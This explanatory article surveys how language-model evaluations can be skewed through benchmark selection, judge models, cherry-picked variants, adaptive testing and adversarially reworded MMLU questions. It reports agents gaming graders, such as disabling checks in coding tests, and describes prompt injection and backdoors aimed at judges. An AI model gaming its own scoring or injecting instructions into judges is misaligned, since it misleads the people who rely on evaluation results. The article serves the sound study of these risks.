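# How automated evaluations of language models can be manipulated through benchmark selection, model judges and tool use

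## How a language model runs an evaluation, and who can interfere with it

An evaluation gives a language model a set of tasks and turns its answers into a score. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A harness, the software around the benchmark, gives the tasks to the model, runs its tools and computes the score. People use the scores to choose between models, decide whether a model is ready for deployment and judge its risks.

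For a long time, harnesses scored answers by fixed rules. These work well for multiple-choice questions but badly for prose. For example, a rule that requires the word "twelve" marks "a dozen" wrong. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) explains that metrics that count shared word sequences often correlate poorly with human opinion on open-ended tasks, and that human raters are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore began to use one language model to grade another. Language models now also choose benchmarks, write scoring code and make tool calls, which are actions through software such as a search, a download or a command.

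Each of these jobs gives somebody a way to move the reported score without any change in what the evaluated model can do.

### From a sentence to a score

One-Eval, which researchers at Peking University and other Chinese institutions released in March 2026, does nearly all of these jobs. A user types what they want to know about a model, and the software plans the evaluation, runs it and writes a report. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) follows one real request through the system, from a user who wanted broad coverage of general knowledge and a check on some light reasoning.

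A language model first converts the request into a structured record, with fields for the subject areas, any benchmarks the user named, the model under test and special requirements that don't fit the other fields. In this case the model recorded the subject areas as text and reasoning.

One-Eval then looks for benchmarks whose descriptions resemble the request, starting with a gallery of 77 curated benchmarks. In one search mode, it converts the request and each description into vectors, *q* and *d*, and ranks the descriptions by cosine similarity, *q·d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), which reaches 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The threshold for a good match is 0.5. A simpler mode compares words and adds a bonus for shared keywords. Its scores are noisier, so Shen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 to avoid losing relevant benchmarks. If too few benchmarks meet the threshold,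 One-Eval searches the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing datasets and models, and adds what it finds to the pool.

This is dynamic benchmark selection, in which benchmarks are chosen during the evaluation, in response to a request or to earlier results, instead of coming from a fixed list. The similarity score compares a request with a benchmark's description, so a benchmark can rank high even if its questions are poor. The gallery offers limited protection because its entry criteria were technical. Shen and colleagues collected public datasets, discarded those that would not load or parse, and kept those that ran from end to end.

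The plan for the example request included MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. The user can approve the list of benchmarks, edit it or send the software back a step. A language model reads the user's comments and decides whether to continue or go back. The model can also whitelist an automatic warning so that the same warning no longer interrupts the run.

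Next, the system downloads the datasets and decides which part of each to use and what its columns mean. One-Eval has stored, expert-checked settings for common benchmarks and works out the settings for others during the run. It used the test portion of GSM8K and the validation portion of TruthfulQA, which has no test portion. It mapped GSM8K's "question" field to the input and its "answer" field to the target.

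One instruction at this stage can affect representativeness, which is how well the chosen tasks reflect the use that someone draws a conclusion about. It covers datasets made up of many subjects, with MMLU as its example. According to the instruction, an evaluation typically needs all the subjects, but the model should simplify by recommending the most representative one, or the first in the list if it cannot tell which that is. A user who asked for broad coverage could therefore end up with a score on a single subject. The stored settings may well prevent this for MMLU, but they do not protect less common datasets from the Hub.

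One-Eval then needs a metric for each benchmark. If the benchmark's metadata specifies one, the software uses it. Otherwise a language model reads sample questions and picks a metric from a library, with a rule-based default as a fallback. The choice affects what the score measures, since one of the library's code metrics parses a program and checks its complexity without running it, so a program could score well and still produce wrong output. The harness then runs the evaluated model, pairs its answers with the reference answers and computes the scores. The final report breaks the scores down by capability, cause of failure and individual case.

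Shen and colleagues tested the planning stages on 100 requests from six areas, including mathematics, code and safety, without human correction. In 99 cases the software interpreted the request correctly and found at least one candidate benchmark. In 85 of those it also got the subset, split and field mapping right, and in 84 it also identified the task type and recommended metrics. The median request took about 11.4 minutes.

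The results are good, but the test was narrow. It stopped just before the evaluated model would have answered anything, so it measured only whether One-Eval could produce a plan that runs. It did not measure whether the chosen benchmarks represented what the user had asked about, and nobody was trying to mislead the software. The 14 cases that fell between the first two checkpoints also matter, because errors at that point make the run crash or produce meaningless results. A crash is better because somebody notices it.

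Evidence from a related problem suggests that there can be a large gap between evaluation code that runs and code that measures something meaningful. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had coding assistants write evaluations for 20 agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They counted a success only if the code ran the first time and gave a meaningful result. Code failed if it returned all zeros, ran on invented data, or used the agent's own predictions as the correct answers, which gave every agent the same score. Packaged instructions, templates and up-to-date documentation on evaluation raised the success rate from 17.5% to 65%. Without that help, the assistants often planned to assess meaning carefully but then wrote code that counted keywords.

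One-Eval's first release covers only text benchmarks. The project's page, OpenDCAI's *One-Eval* (2026), lists agent tasks in isolated computing environments as future work. Other systems already evaluate agents. *A^2E* (2026) describes an engine that runs agents on many benchmarks. The engine computes success rates, delays and costs by rule, and uses a language model to score what rules cannot express, such as the quality of the agent's reasoning.

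### What a judge computes

A language model in that scoring role is a judge: it scores or compares answers by their meaning. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define it as a function:

*R* = *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*X*<sub>n</sub>, *C*)

*X*<sub>n</sub> is the set of *n* submitted answers. *C* is the evaluation context, which can include the instructions, criteria, worked examples and earlier conversation. θ is the judge's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and *R* is the verdict. In pointwise judging, *n* is 1 and the judge scores the answer on a scale. In pairwise judging, *n* is 2 and the judge chooses the better answer. When there are more answers, the judge ranks them.

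Suppose the question is how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. The reference answer, which is known to be correct, is "8 minutes 20 seconds". Answer A is "500 seconds". Answer B is "a little over eight minutes, because the light has to cross 150 million kilometres". The rubric, the written criteria the judge must apply, gives three points for a correct time and two for an explanation. A pointwise judge would probably give A three points and B five, and a pairwise judge with the same rubric would choose B. If someone replaces the line about explanations with one about precision, A wins, even though neither answer has changed.

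The reference answer in this example lets the judge check that 500 seconds is right without needing any astronomy. Many judges have no reference answer, as Yu notes, and their verdicts then depend on the rubric and on what the judge model learned in training. Yu also describes checklist methods, which split a broad question about quality into many small ones, and judges that are themselves agents. An agent judge can follow another agent's steps and check, for example, whether its code compiled halfway through the task.

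Benchmarks often use both rules and model judges. *AgencyBench* (2026) uses rules to check whatever has a verifiable answer, such as whether the agent produced a specific file, and a judge to score matters such as the look of a game. Both methods give a score from 0 to 10, so the score alone doesn't show which method produced it.

The formula also shows where a judge can be attacked. An attacker can corrupt θ by interfering with the judge's training, write an *X* that addresses the judge instead of answering the question, or edit *C*. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 863 works on judges and security, selected 45, and found eight in which the judge was the target of an attack. They sort these by when the attack happens. Training-time attacks include manipulating rubrics and poisoning training data, which can plant a backdoor (a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off). Inference-time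 attacks, made while the finished judge is at work, include small changes to the text, such as inserted symbols, and prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads and meant to be treated as an instruction.

The division is useful, but rubrics don't fit it well. It groups rubric editing with training-time attacks, although a rubric belongs to *C* and someone can edit it without changing the judge's parameters. This grouping makes most sense when the judge's verdicts are used to train another model. For an ordinary evaluation, it is more practical to ask who has write access to the rubric.

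### Who controls what

The same question applies to the whole evaluation. Five parties have some control over it, and each of them controls different things.

| Who | What they control | How it can change a score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the evaluated model | Training data; the complete system that takes the test; which results to publish | Training on test questions; entering a different system from the one named; publishing only the good results |
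| Author of submitted text | The words the judge reads | Text aimed at the judge instead of the question |
| Publisher of a benchmark or tool | Questions, reference answers, descriptions, associated training data, tool output | Wrong or slanted questions; a description written to attract selection; instructions inside a tool's output |
| Person who runs the evaluation | The request, the benchmarks, the judge, the rubric, the harness settings | Benchmarks that suit one model; a rubric that rewards one style |
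| Evaluated agent | Its commands, file edits and tool calls during the run | Looking up answers; interfering with the tests or the scoring |

The developer's row covers more than the model, because a score reported under a model's name comes from a whole system. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the system's parts: the model, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the retrieved documents, the supporting software and a final step that edits the output. The paper shows that for any system that passes a finite set of test inputs, another system with at least one different part passes them too, so outputs alone cannot establish which system took the test. Replacing the declared model, Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen2.5-7B even raised the acceptance rate from 92.8% to 100%. The paper proposes that evaluators record a cryptographic fingerprint of each declared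 part. These fingerprints reveal any change to those parts, including harmless ones, but miss changes to undeclared parts.

In an ordinary benchmark run, the evaluated model writes the submitted text, and the developer is responsible for it. In a competition or a review system, the author may be a stranger. Al Masoud and colleagues distinguish these content authors from attackers who can change the judge's own instructions. The distinction matters in practice because anyone who may submit an answer can try to manipulate the judge through the text, while changing the instructions requires access to the evaluation itself.

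Publishers of data and tools can reach the evaluator in a similar way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes agent hijacking as a form of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in. One-Eval reads the description pages of outside datasets when it configures them, so it takes in text that strangers wrote. Shen and colleagues did not test what happens when such a page contains instructions.

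A publisher can also tamper with the evaluated model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers a publisher who releases training data that raise a model's benchmark score and also plant a backdoor in the model. The higher score gives a developer a reason to use the data. In experiments with small Qwen and Gemma models, the benchmark score rose in all 30 configurations.

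Nothing keeps these parties separate, either. Wu and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with hidden questions. Its creator, Epoch AI, did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation until after OpenAI had announced its own result on it. This is a good reason to want earlier disclosure, but it isn't evidence that anyone altered a score.

The interference in the last row of the table needs no human attacker. *BenchShield* (2026), a design for protecting agent benchmarks, treats the evaluated agent and any untrusted code it runs as the adversary. The agent can run arbitrary commands, edit files, use the web and adapt to feedback. The design treats the host machine, the operating system, the software that isolates the agent, and its own components as trusted. Even the code that comes with a task is untrusted outside a defined scoring boundary.

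### Manipulation, mistakes and reward hacking

A score can be wrong without deliberate manipulation, in which a person sets out to make it misleading. Much of what goes wrong in evaluations is unintentional, such as the coding assistants' all-zero metrics or a field mapping that points to the wrong column. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath's questions after an internal review found errors in some of them. Honest errors can lower a score as well as raise it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may fail a task because of how the benchmark packages or evaluates the work, rather than because it lacks the ability.

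Contamination occurs when the evaluated model is exposed to test questions or answers before or during the test. Wu and colleagues note that it can be intentional or accidental. A developer may add test questions to the training data to climb a ranking, or may unknowingly collect them with a large batch of web pages. The inflated score may look the same in both cases.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. It can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the scoring doesn't check exactly what the evaluator wanted and a system finds the gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found models that crashed a server with a generic denial-of-service attack when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability, and models that disabled checks in coding tests. CAISI calls this grader gaming. It uses the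 term solution contamination for cases in which a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a walkthrough published online. NIST explains that the problem is especially acute with agents because the ability to run code opens many unintended ways to solve a task.

These categories overlap. An agent that finds a walkthrough online contaminates its own test, though nobody at the developer planned it. If the developer then learns what happened and advertises the score anyway, what began as an accident becomes deliberate deception. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of how the score was produced, beyond the score itself.

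### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The research on these problems draws on five kinds of evidence, and it is easy to ask too much of any one of them.

Recalculating published scores takes fewer resources than the other methods. Researchers recompute existing results with different benchmarks, weights or statistical models. This can show how much a ranking depends on the original evaluators' choices, but not why they made them. A NIST report applies a family of regression models to results from 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks, and estimates how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from.

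Controlled experiments can establish cause because they change one thing and keep everything else the same. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the verdict or choice the attacker wants. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested scripted attacks on three machine-learning tasks, with 40 runs of each. Without protection, in every run the script could both tamper with the evaluator and access data it should not have used. Locking the evaluation code stopped the tampering but still left the data exposed in every run. These results are strong evidence about the defence, but they don't show how often an agent would try either thing unprompted, because the experimenters wrote the attack. Many such experiments also use small or older models, and a rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

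Validation studies compare a judge with human labels or known answers. *AgencyBench* compared its judge's ratings with human ratings on 50 tasks and reports a kappa of 0.93, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. But agreement depends heavily on the question. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to decide which of two generated evaluations was better, and it picked the same overall winner as the human majority in 39 of 40 cases. When asked which evaluation had the better plan, it matched the humans only half the time. Both studies used ordinary submissions, so a judge that does well on them may still be fooled by an answer written to manipulate it.

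A software audit checks the harness and scoring code for flaws, and can show that a route to a false score exists. Whether anyone has used that route is a separate question. *BenchShield* gives different verdicts for an exposed route, a route that has actually been used, and a case with too little evidence to tell. It does not claim that the scoring measures what the evaluators intended.

Only records of real evaluations can show that something happened outside an experiment. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* uses material that benchmarks already save, such as the agent's steps and the grading code, to check whether a pass came from traceable work and whether the agent's claim to have finished matches the verified outcome. NIST describes how CAISI, which had too many transcripts for people to read, gave language models a rubric of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to include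 and exclude and a category for anything else. Their findings are evidence about those particular runs, and any count depends on what the models can detect. Because these models are also acting as judges, their verdicts need checking too.

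## What recalculated scores show about the choice of benchmarks

Take two invented models, A and B, and four benchmarks scored out of 100.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 66 | 56 | 66 |

B has the higher average across the four benchmarks and wins three of them. But someone who reports only two benchmarks can choose among six pairs, and A leads on the three that include Benchmark 1. On Benchmarks 1 and 2, for example, A averages 75 and B averages 71. If they report three benchmarks, A still leads in two of the four possible sets. Every score in the table is correct, but the winner depends on whether Benchmark 1 is included and how much of the average it makes up.

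Eight tasks can form 255 different sets. Software that picks benchmarks to suit a request, such as One-Eval, also chooses one of these sets, even if nobody means to favour a model.

### How far the choice of tasks moves a ranking

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) named this problem and measured it on real scores. They recomputed the average scores of 55 models on different combinations of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three models.

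The second number makes the changes in ranking seem larger than they are. Two models swapping second and third place is enough to create a new ordering, and many of the 55 models were variants of the same architecture, so small differences may have separated them. The number of winners is more informative, because it shows that a person free to choose four tasks could have put any of six models first, but none of the other 49.

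Dehghani and colleagues found the same limit when they compared a handful of architectures on selected sets of tasks. Choosing the tasks can move a good model into first place, but it does much less for a poor one. The Switch Transformer led on all eight tasks together, while the Universal Transformer led on a task that tests what a pronoun refers to, and a mixture-of-experts model led on one that tests word meanings. Three architectures that did poorly on most tasks did not reach the top five in any set shown.

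The choice of tasks also affected rankings outside language. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 image models on 19 tasks, and 12 different models came first on at least one task. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, leaving out a single task was enough to change the winner. Rankings also depended on how scores were combined. On a set of Atari games, the mean and the median ranked the methods differently because a few games with very high scores dominate the mean.

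On SuperGLUE, the Kendall correlation between the ranking of models on a single task and their ranking on the full benchmark averaged 0.648. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that the two rankings agree on a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models, which here is about 82%. Part of that agreement is automatic, since each task also counts towards the full average. A single task therefore usually orders two models as the full benchmark does, but it differs often enough for someone to find a favourable task by looking.

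### The gain from publishing only the best result

A developer can also keep the same benchmarks, submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score. The expected gain is easy to derive.

Suppose that *K* variants are equally good and all deserve the score μ. The measured score of variant *k* is

*S*<sub>k</sub> = μ + σ*Z*<sub>k</sub>

where σ is the noise of the pipeline, meaning how much a score typically moves when somebody repeats the evaluation with other questions, voters, prompts or judges. Each *Z*<sub>k</sub> is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer publishes the largest score. Adding μ and multiplying by σ don't affect which variant comes first, so the largest score is μ + σ·max(*Z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z*<sub>K</sub>), and the expected gain over the deserved score is

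E[max(*Z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z*<sub>K</sub>)] · σ

With one variant, the expected maximum is 0, so a single entry gains nothing on average. The expected maximum rises to about 0.56 standard deviations of the noise for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for a hundred. If the noise is 3 percentage points, a developer with ten equally good variants can expect to publish a score 4.6 points too high. The first few variants bring most of the gain, so a rule that cut the number of entries from a hundred to ten would remove less than 40% of it, while halving the noise would halve the gain for any number of variants.

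The formula overestimates the exaggeration because real variants differ in quality. If their true scores vary with standard deviation τ, some of the winner's lead is real, and the expected exaggeration falls to E[max] · σ²/√(σ² + τ²), which is about 29% less when τ equals σ. Errors shared by all variants don't affect which one the developer chooses. For example, if every variant takes the same unusually easy questions, all their scores rise together.

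In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. He set *K* at 27, the number of private Llama 4 variants that earlier research had counted on the site.

Arena ratings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model rated *D* points above another has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>), ignoring ties. Equal ratings mean 50%, a lead of 45 points means about 56%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%.

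Messing had three judge models score each of 4,676 recorded matches under five wordings of the instructions. He then repeatedly resampled the matches and looked at how much the ratings varied. The middle column below gives the expected gain on those matches, of which the typical model had only 163. The right-hand column gives his projection for 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard.

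| Who decides the matches | Gain at 163 matches per model | Projected gain at 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 Elo | 10 Elo |
| One judge, one wording | 56 Elo | 41 Elo |
| Three judges, five wordings, averaged | 32 Elo | 7 Elo |

The right-hand column is a better guide to a live leaderboard than the smaller sample, from which people often quote results like these. Noise from sampling voters shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Going from 163 to 3,464 votes should cut it to about 22%, and 22% of 45 is 10, which matches the projection. The effect of a single judge's quirks does not shrink as it decides more matches. The trick therefore gains a developer little once human votes have accumulated, but most of the gain remains when the scores come from one judge and one wording.

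The drop from 32 to 7 also follows the square-root rule. This suggests that the projection leaves almost no lasting error in the averaged version, which makes sense if the three judges and five wordings are the only ones the experiment considers. If the three judges shared a bias, this calculation could not detect the resulting error.

The 41 points also depend on who chooses the judge. Messing treats the judge and its instructions, like the sample of voters, as something a developer can exploit. This fits a developer who privately tries several configurations and reports the one with the best result. On a leaderboard that uses the same judge for everyone, the judge's general leniency would help all variants equally, and only its preference for particular variants would help a developer pick a winner. The gain there may well be smaller. A developer could still train a model to please that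 judge, but the formula covers only gains from luck, not from exploiting a known bias.

Ignoring this noise also makes ordinary error bars too narrow. In a simulation on the Arena data, Messing built 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording. The intervals performed reasonably with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average verdict across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed them around the average for one judge and one wording.

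Messing found a similar problem in the published results of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The results include intervals showing how much scores vary when the same tasks are run again. These intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for different tasks and different harnesses, none of the 16 pairs could be separated. The models in each pair may still differ in ability, but the data are too noisy to rank them, and a developer could have moved up the ranking by choosing among harnesses.

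The best way to reduce noise depends on where it comes from. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score, so extra judges helped most. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.) On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt only 2.7%. The 2.7% excludes a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter as the answer and led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%, so one badly written instruction can add more variance than the choice of questions.

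### When software chooses each question

Some evaluations choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, usually to reduce costs. Once a model has answered fifty easy questions correctly, another easy one reveals little, so the software selects questions near the limit of the model's ability.

Most such systems borrow a formula from school testing called the Rasch model:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

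Here *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *p* is the chance of a correct answer. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in units called logits. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one logit higher.

Ding, Pan and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *AutoJudger* to test models that read both text and images. They first estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 60 other models. A test begins with a varied set of questions. After each answer, the software estimates the model's ability as the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. It keeps only the questions that the model is expected to get right 20% to 80% of the time, which are those with a difficulty within about 1.4 logits of its estimated ability. From these, it selects the five that differ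 most in content from the questions already asked. A language model then picks one of the five, using a running summary of topics, difficulty and accuracy.

Ding and colleagues tested 17 models this way with 5% of the questions in each of four benchmarks, and counted how many pairs of models came out in the same order as on the full benchmark. On MMT-Bench, 92% of pairs did, compared with 86% for random questions. On SEEDBench, random questions did slightly better, at 93% to 91%. In a separate comparison on MMT-Bench, replacing the language model's picks with weighted random sampling reduced agreement from 93% to 87%. Anyone who could influence those picks could presumably influence the ranking as well.

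*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler estimate and has a language model write the new questions. The evaluated model first answers batches of three questions from an existing benchmark. A correct answer earns 1 point for an easy question, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one, and questions without a difficulty label count as medium. The next questions are easy if the average score is at most 0.5, medium if it is above 0.5 but at most 1, and hard if it is above 1.

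Three correct answers to unlabelled questions give an average of 1.5, so the next question is hard. If the grader wrongly rejects one of them, the average falls to 1.0 and the next question is only medium. One grading mistake therefore changes the rest of the test as well as the score. In these experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, graded the answers and was also one of the four models evaluated. Shi and colleagues did not check whether this gave it an advantage. In their main test, models mostly did better on the original questions after reading JudgeAgent's advice. This is evidence that the advice was useful, but not much evidence of whether the difficulty levels matched the models' abilities.

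Neither team tampered with the question pool or the difficulty estimates, so the effect of doing so is an inference from how the methods work. If every recorded difficulty were half a logit too high, every ability estimate would be half a logit too high as well, and the ranking wouldn't change. But if only the hard questions had inflated difficulties, strong models would gain and weak ones wouldn't, because an adaptive test gives hard questions mainly to strong models. The measured gaps between strong and weak models would then be too wide.

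Contamination could have a similar effect. If a developer has trained a model on the hard questions, the model answers them correctly, its estimated ability rises, and the software gives it more hard questions. In a test that uses 5% of the pool, each leaked question that comes up also counts about twenty times as much as it would in the full benchmark. Ding and colleagues list biased difficulty estimates as a main limitation of their system. They add that estimates go out of date as models improve, and recommend updating them with stronger models.

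A skewed pool is harder to notice. If a mathematics pool contains almost no geometry, the software can choose good questions from it and still not reveal that a model is bad at geometry. AutoJudger looks for questions that differ from those already asked, which gives some protection against a publisher who floods the pool with near-copies. But this also favours unusual questions, which may poorly represent what users need.

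*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses question banks for four abilities, such as following constraints and holding to a correct answer when a user pushes back. Nine reference models answered each question 40 times, and their pass rates determined its difficulty. The software tests a new model by choosing questions with an estimated pass probability closest to 50%, because these should be the most informative. If the new model is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search combines basic requests with additions that make them harder, such as length limits or persuasive objections, until it finds questions that the model passes about half the time. The reference models then answer these new questions too, which places the questions on the same difficulty scale.

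Wang and colleagues compared adaptive estimates with estimates from the full question bank for five new models. Within the range of the reference models, the two estimates differed by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average, depending on the ability. Outside that range, before the software had added new questions, they differed by about 0.4 to 0.7 logits for three of the four abilities. An error of 0.7 logits would make a 50% chance of success look like 67%, or a 67% chance look like 50%.

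Errors of this size changed the order of models. With the full bank, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored higher than Falcon-H1R-7B at resisting a user's pressure, by 3.13 to 2.47. The adaptive test put Falcon ahead, by 2.40 to 1.78. New questions brought the adaptive and full-bank estimates closer in five of the six cases that Wang and colleagues completed, though a gap of about 0.6 remained for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. No one was trying to manipulate the test, and the full-bank estimates can also be wrong. But the result shows that an adaptive test can misplace a model when the reference models used to set the questions' difficulty are too weak. This is a particular risk with new models, which are often stronger than the reference models.

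### Choosing a set that represents something

Cost often forces evaluators to use a smaller set of benchmarks, but they can at least choose one that ranks models the same way as the full collection. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, compared several ways to choose such a set. One of the best, farthest-first selection, turns a description of each dataset into a list of numbers and starts with the dataset farthest from the average. It then repeatedly adds the dataset least like any already in the set.

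For methods that classify time series, such as heart readings, Gusev and Zaytsev's best strategy needed only five of 112 datasets to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order. Choosing by description also beat random choice on 57 tasks for text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors. For recommender systems, it did little or no better than random choice.

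The 0.95 is an average over many trials, but an evaluator uses only one set of datasets. For time series, the typical successful method needed five datasets to reach an average correlation of 0.90, and 11 for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 0.90. For recommender systems, no method's lower end reached 0.90 with 20 datasets or fewer.

A selection of benchmarks can also correlate well with the full ranking and still misplace the best model. On the text-embedding tasks, farthest-first selection preserved the overall order better than random choice but did worse on mean reciprocal rank, which usually depends on how high the true winner is placed. Someone who only wants to know which model is best might have done better with a random set.

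The method also depends on good descriptions of the datasets. In a simulation by Gusev and Zaytsev, farthest-first selection with accurate descriptions nearly halved the error compared with random choice. When they buried the useful information in noise, the advantage almost disappeared. A publisher who controls how its dataset is described might therefore have some influence over whether the software selects it, although Gusev and Zaytsev did not test this.

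The deeper problem is that any bias in the full collection passes into the smaller one, because Gusev and Zaytsev take the ranking on the full collection as the target. In the example of A and B, Benchmarks 2 and 4 preserve the full ranking perfectly but are the wrong pair for a user whose work resembles Benchmark 1, the only benchmark on which A is better.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew two sets of 45 from more than 300 datasets, each for a different purpose. The first keeps the methods' ranks consistent with those on the whole collection. The second contains datasets that clearly favour either decision trees or neural networks, so that researchers can study why. A ranking from the second set would therefore be a poor guide to how the methods compare on a typical dataset.

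This is why an evaluator should state the intended use before choosing benchmarks, and then weight each task to match. In the example, B leads when each benchmark has a weight of 25%. A leads if Benchmark 1's weight rises above about 32% and the others share the rest equally. A company that expects half its work to resemble Benchmark 1 should prefer A, which scores 70 to B's 67.3 when that benchmark has half the weight.

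Giving every task equal weight is also a choice, and often an accidental one. Dehghani and colleagues point out that two tasks in their image benchmark, one about counting objects and one about distance, use the same pictures, so those pictures count twice. They also note that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, ask a model to relate two or more pieces of text. That format suits some architectures better than others, and it may not represent language understanding in general.

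Changing the weights given to tasks cannot make up for a task the benchmark leaves out. Messing says his method cannot show whether the questions cover what the evaluator wants to measure. His example is a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech, which could give a very precise score and still miss an important part of the problem. More judges and more runs would only make that score more precise. To find the gap, someone who knows the intended use has to compare it with the questions.

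Evaluators can also easily adjust the weights after seeing the results. They can prevent this by publishing the list of benchmarks, the weights and the scoring rule before running the models. An adaptive test has no fixed list of questions, but the evaluator can still set the question pool, the difficulty estimates, the rule for selecting questions and the rule for when the test stops in advance.

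This safeguard is strongest with new or private questions, because many models already have public scores on well-known benchmarks, and a person who has seen those scores can commit in advance to a favourable list. A fixed list also doesn't stop a developer from entering 27 variants. To correct for that, the evaluator needs to record how many variants took the test and retest the winner on fresh questions with new judges. Good luck in the first round doesn't carry over to an independent second round, so the exaggeration described by the formula should disappear on average, as long as the developer has to publish the second score.

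Evaluators can also report the result over many sets of benchmarks. The four benchmarks used to compare A and B form 15 possible sets, counting single benchmarks and the full four. B leads on nine of them and A on six, and all six include Benchmark 1. These counts are much more informative than "B wins by one point" because they show which benchmark the result depends on.

The count can also mislead, because every set comes from the same pool. Suppose a publisher adds two benchmarks that are nearly identical to Benchmark 1, with the same scores. There are now 63 possible sets, and A leads on 50 of them. Dehghani and colleagues mention a partial remedy: group tasks from the same domain and average within each group first. Grouping the three near-copies restores the original table, where B leads on nine of the 15 sets. But someone still has to decide which benchmarks belong together, and that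 decision can also favour a model.

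## Experiments that alter test questions and tool descriptions

Someone who can edit a benchmark's questions has more control than someone who can only choose a favourable set of benchmarks, because they can make a benchmark harder for one particular model without changing its name. Someone who can edit only a benchmark's public description may still influence whether software selects it. Researchers have tested edits to questions directly, but the evidence on descriptions comes from experiments on how agents choose tools.

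### Rewording questions to hurt one model

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, looked for edits to MMLU questions that would make one model fail without affecting others. Let *Q* be a question, *y* its correct answer, *M*<sub>t</sub> the target model and *M*<sub>i</sub> any other model in the comparison. The ideal edited question, *Q*′, satisfies

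*M*<sub>t</sub>(*Q*) = *y*, *M*<sub>t</sub>(*Q*′) ≠ *y*, and *M*<sub>i</sub>(*Q*) = *M*<sub>i</sub>(*Q*′) = *y*

In other words, the target gets the original right and the edited version wrong, while every other model gets both right.

The experiments used 285 MMLU questions and open models with 1 to 11 billion parameters. The software could change the instructions and the question but not the four answer options. The more effective method, BAE, replaces words with alternatives from BERT, an older language model. The software tries one edit after another and checks how each affects the probabilities the target model gives to A, B, C and D, so the attacker has to run the target on their own machine. In the selective version, the software also rejects edits that make the other models answer incorrectly.

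The table shows the selective version of BAE, for comparisons that cover all 285 questions.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Compared with | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% → 58% | Qwen2-1.5B | 58% → 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% → 47% | Mistral-7B | 59% → 51% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69% → 59% | Llama-3.2-3B | 59% → 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% → 48% | Llama-3.2-1B | 45% → 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% → 46% | Llama-3.1-8B | 69% → 71% |

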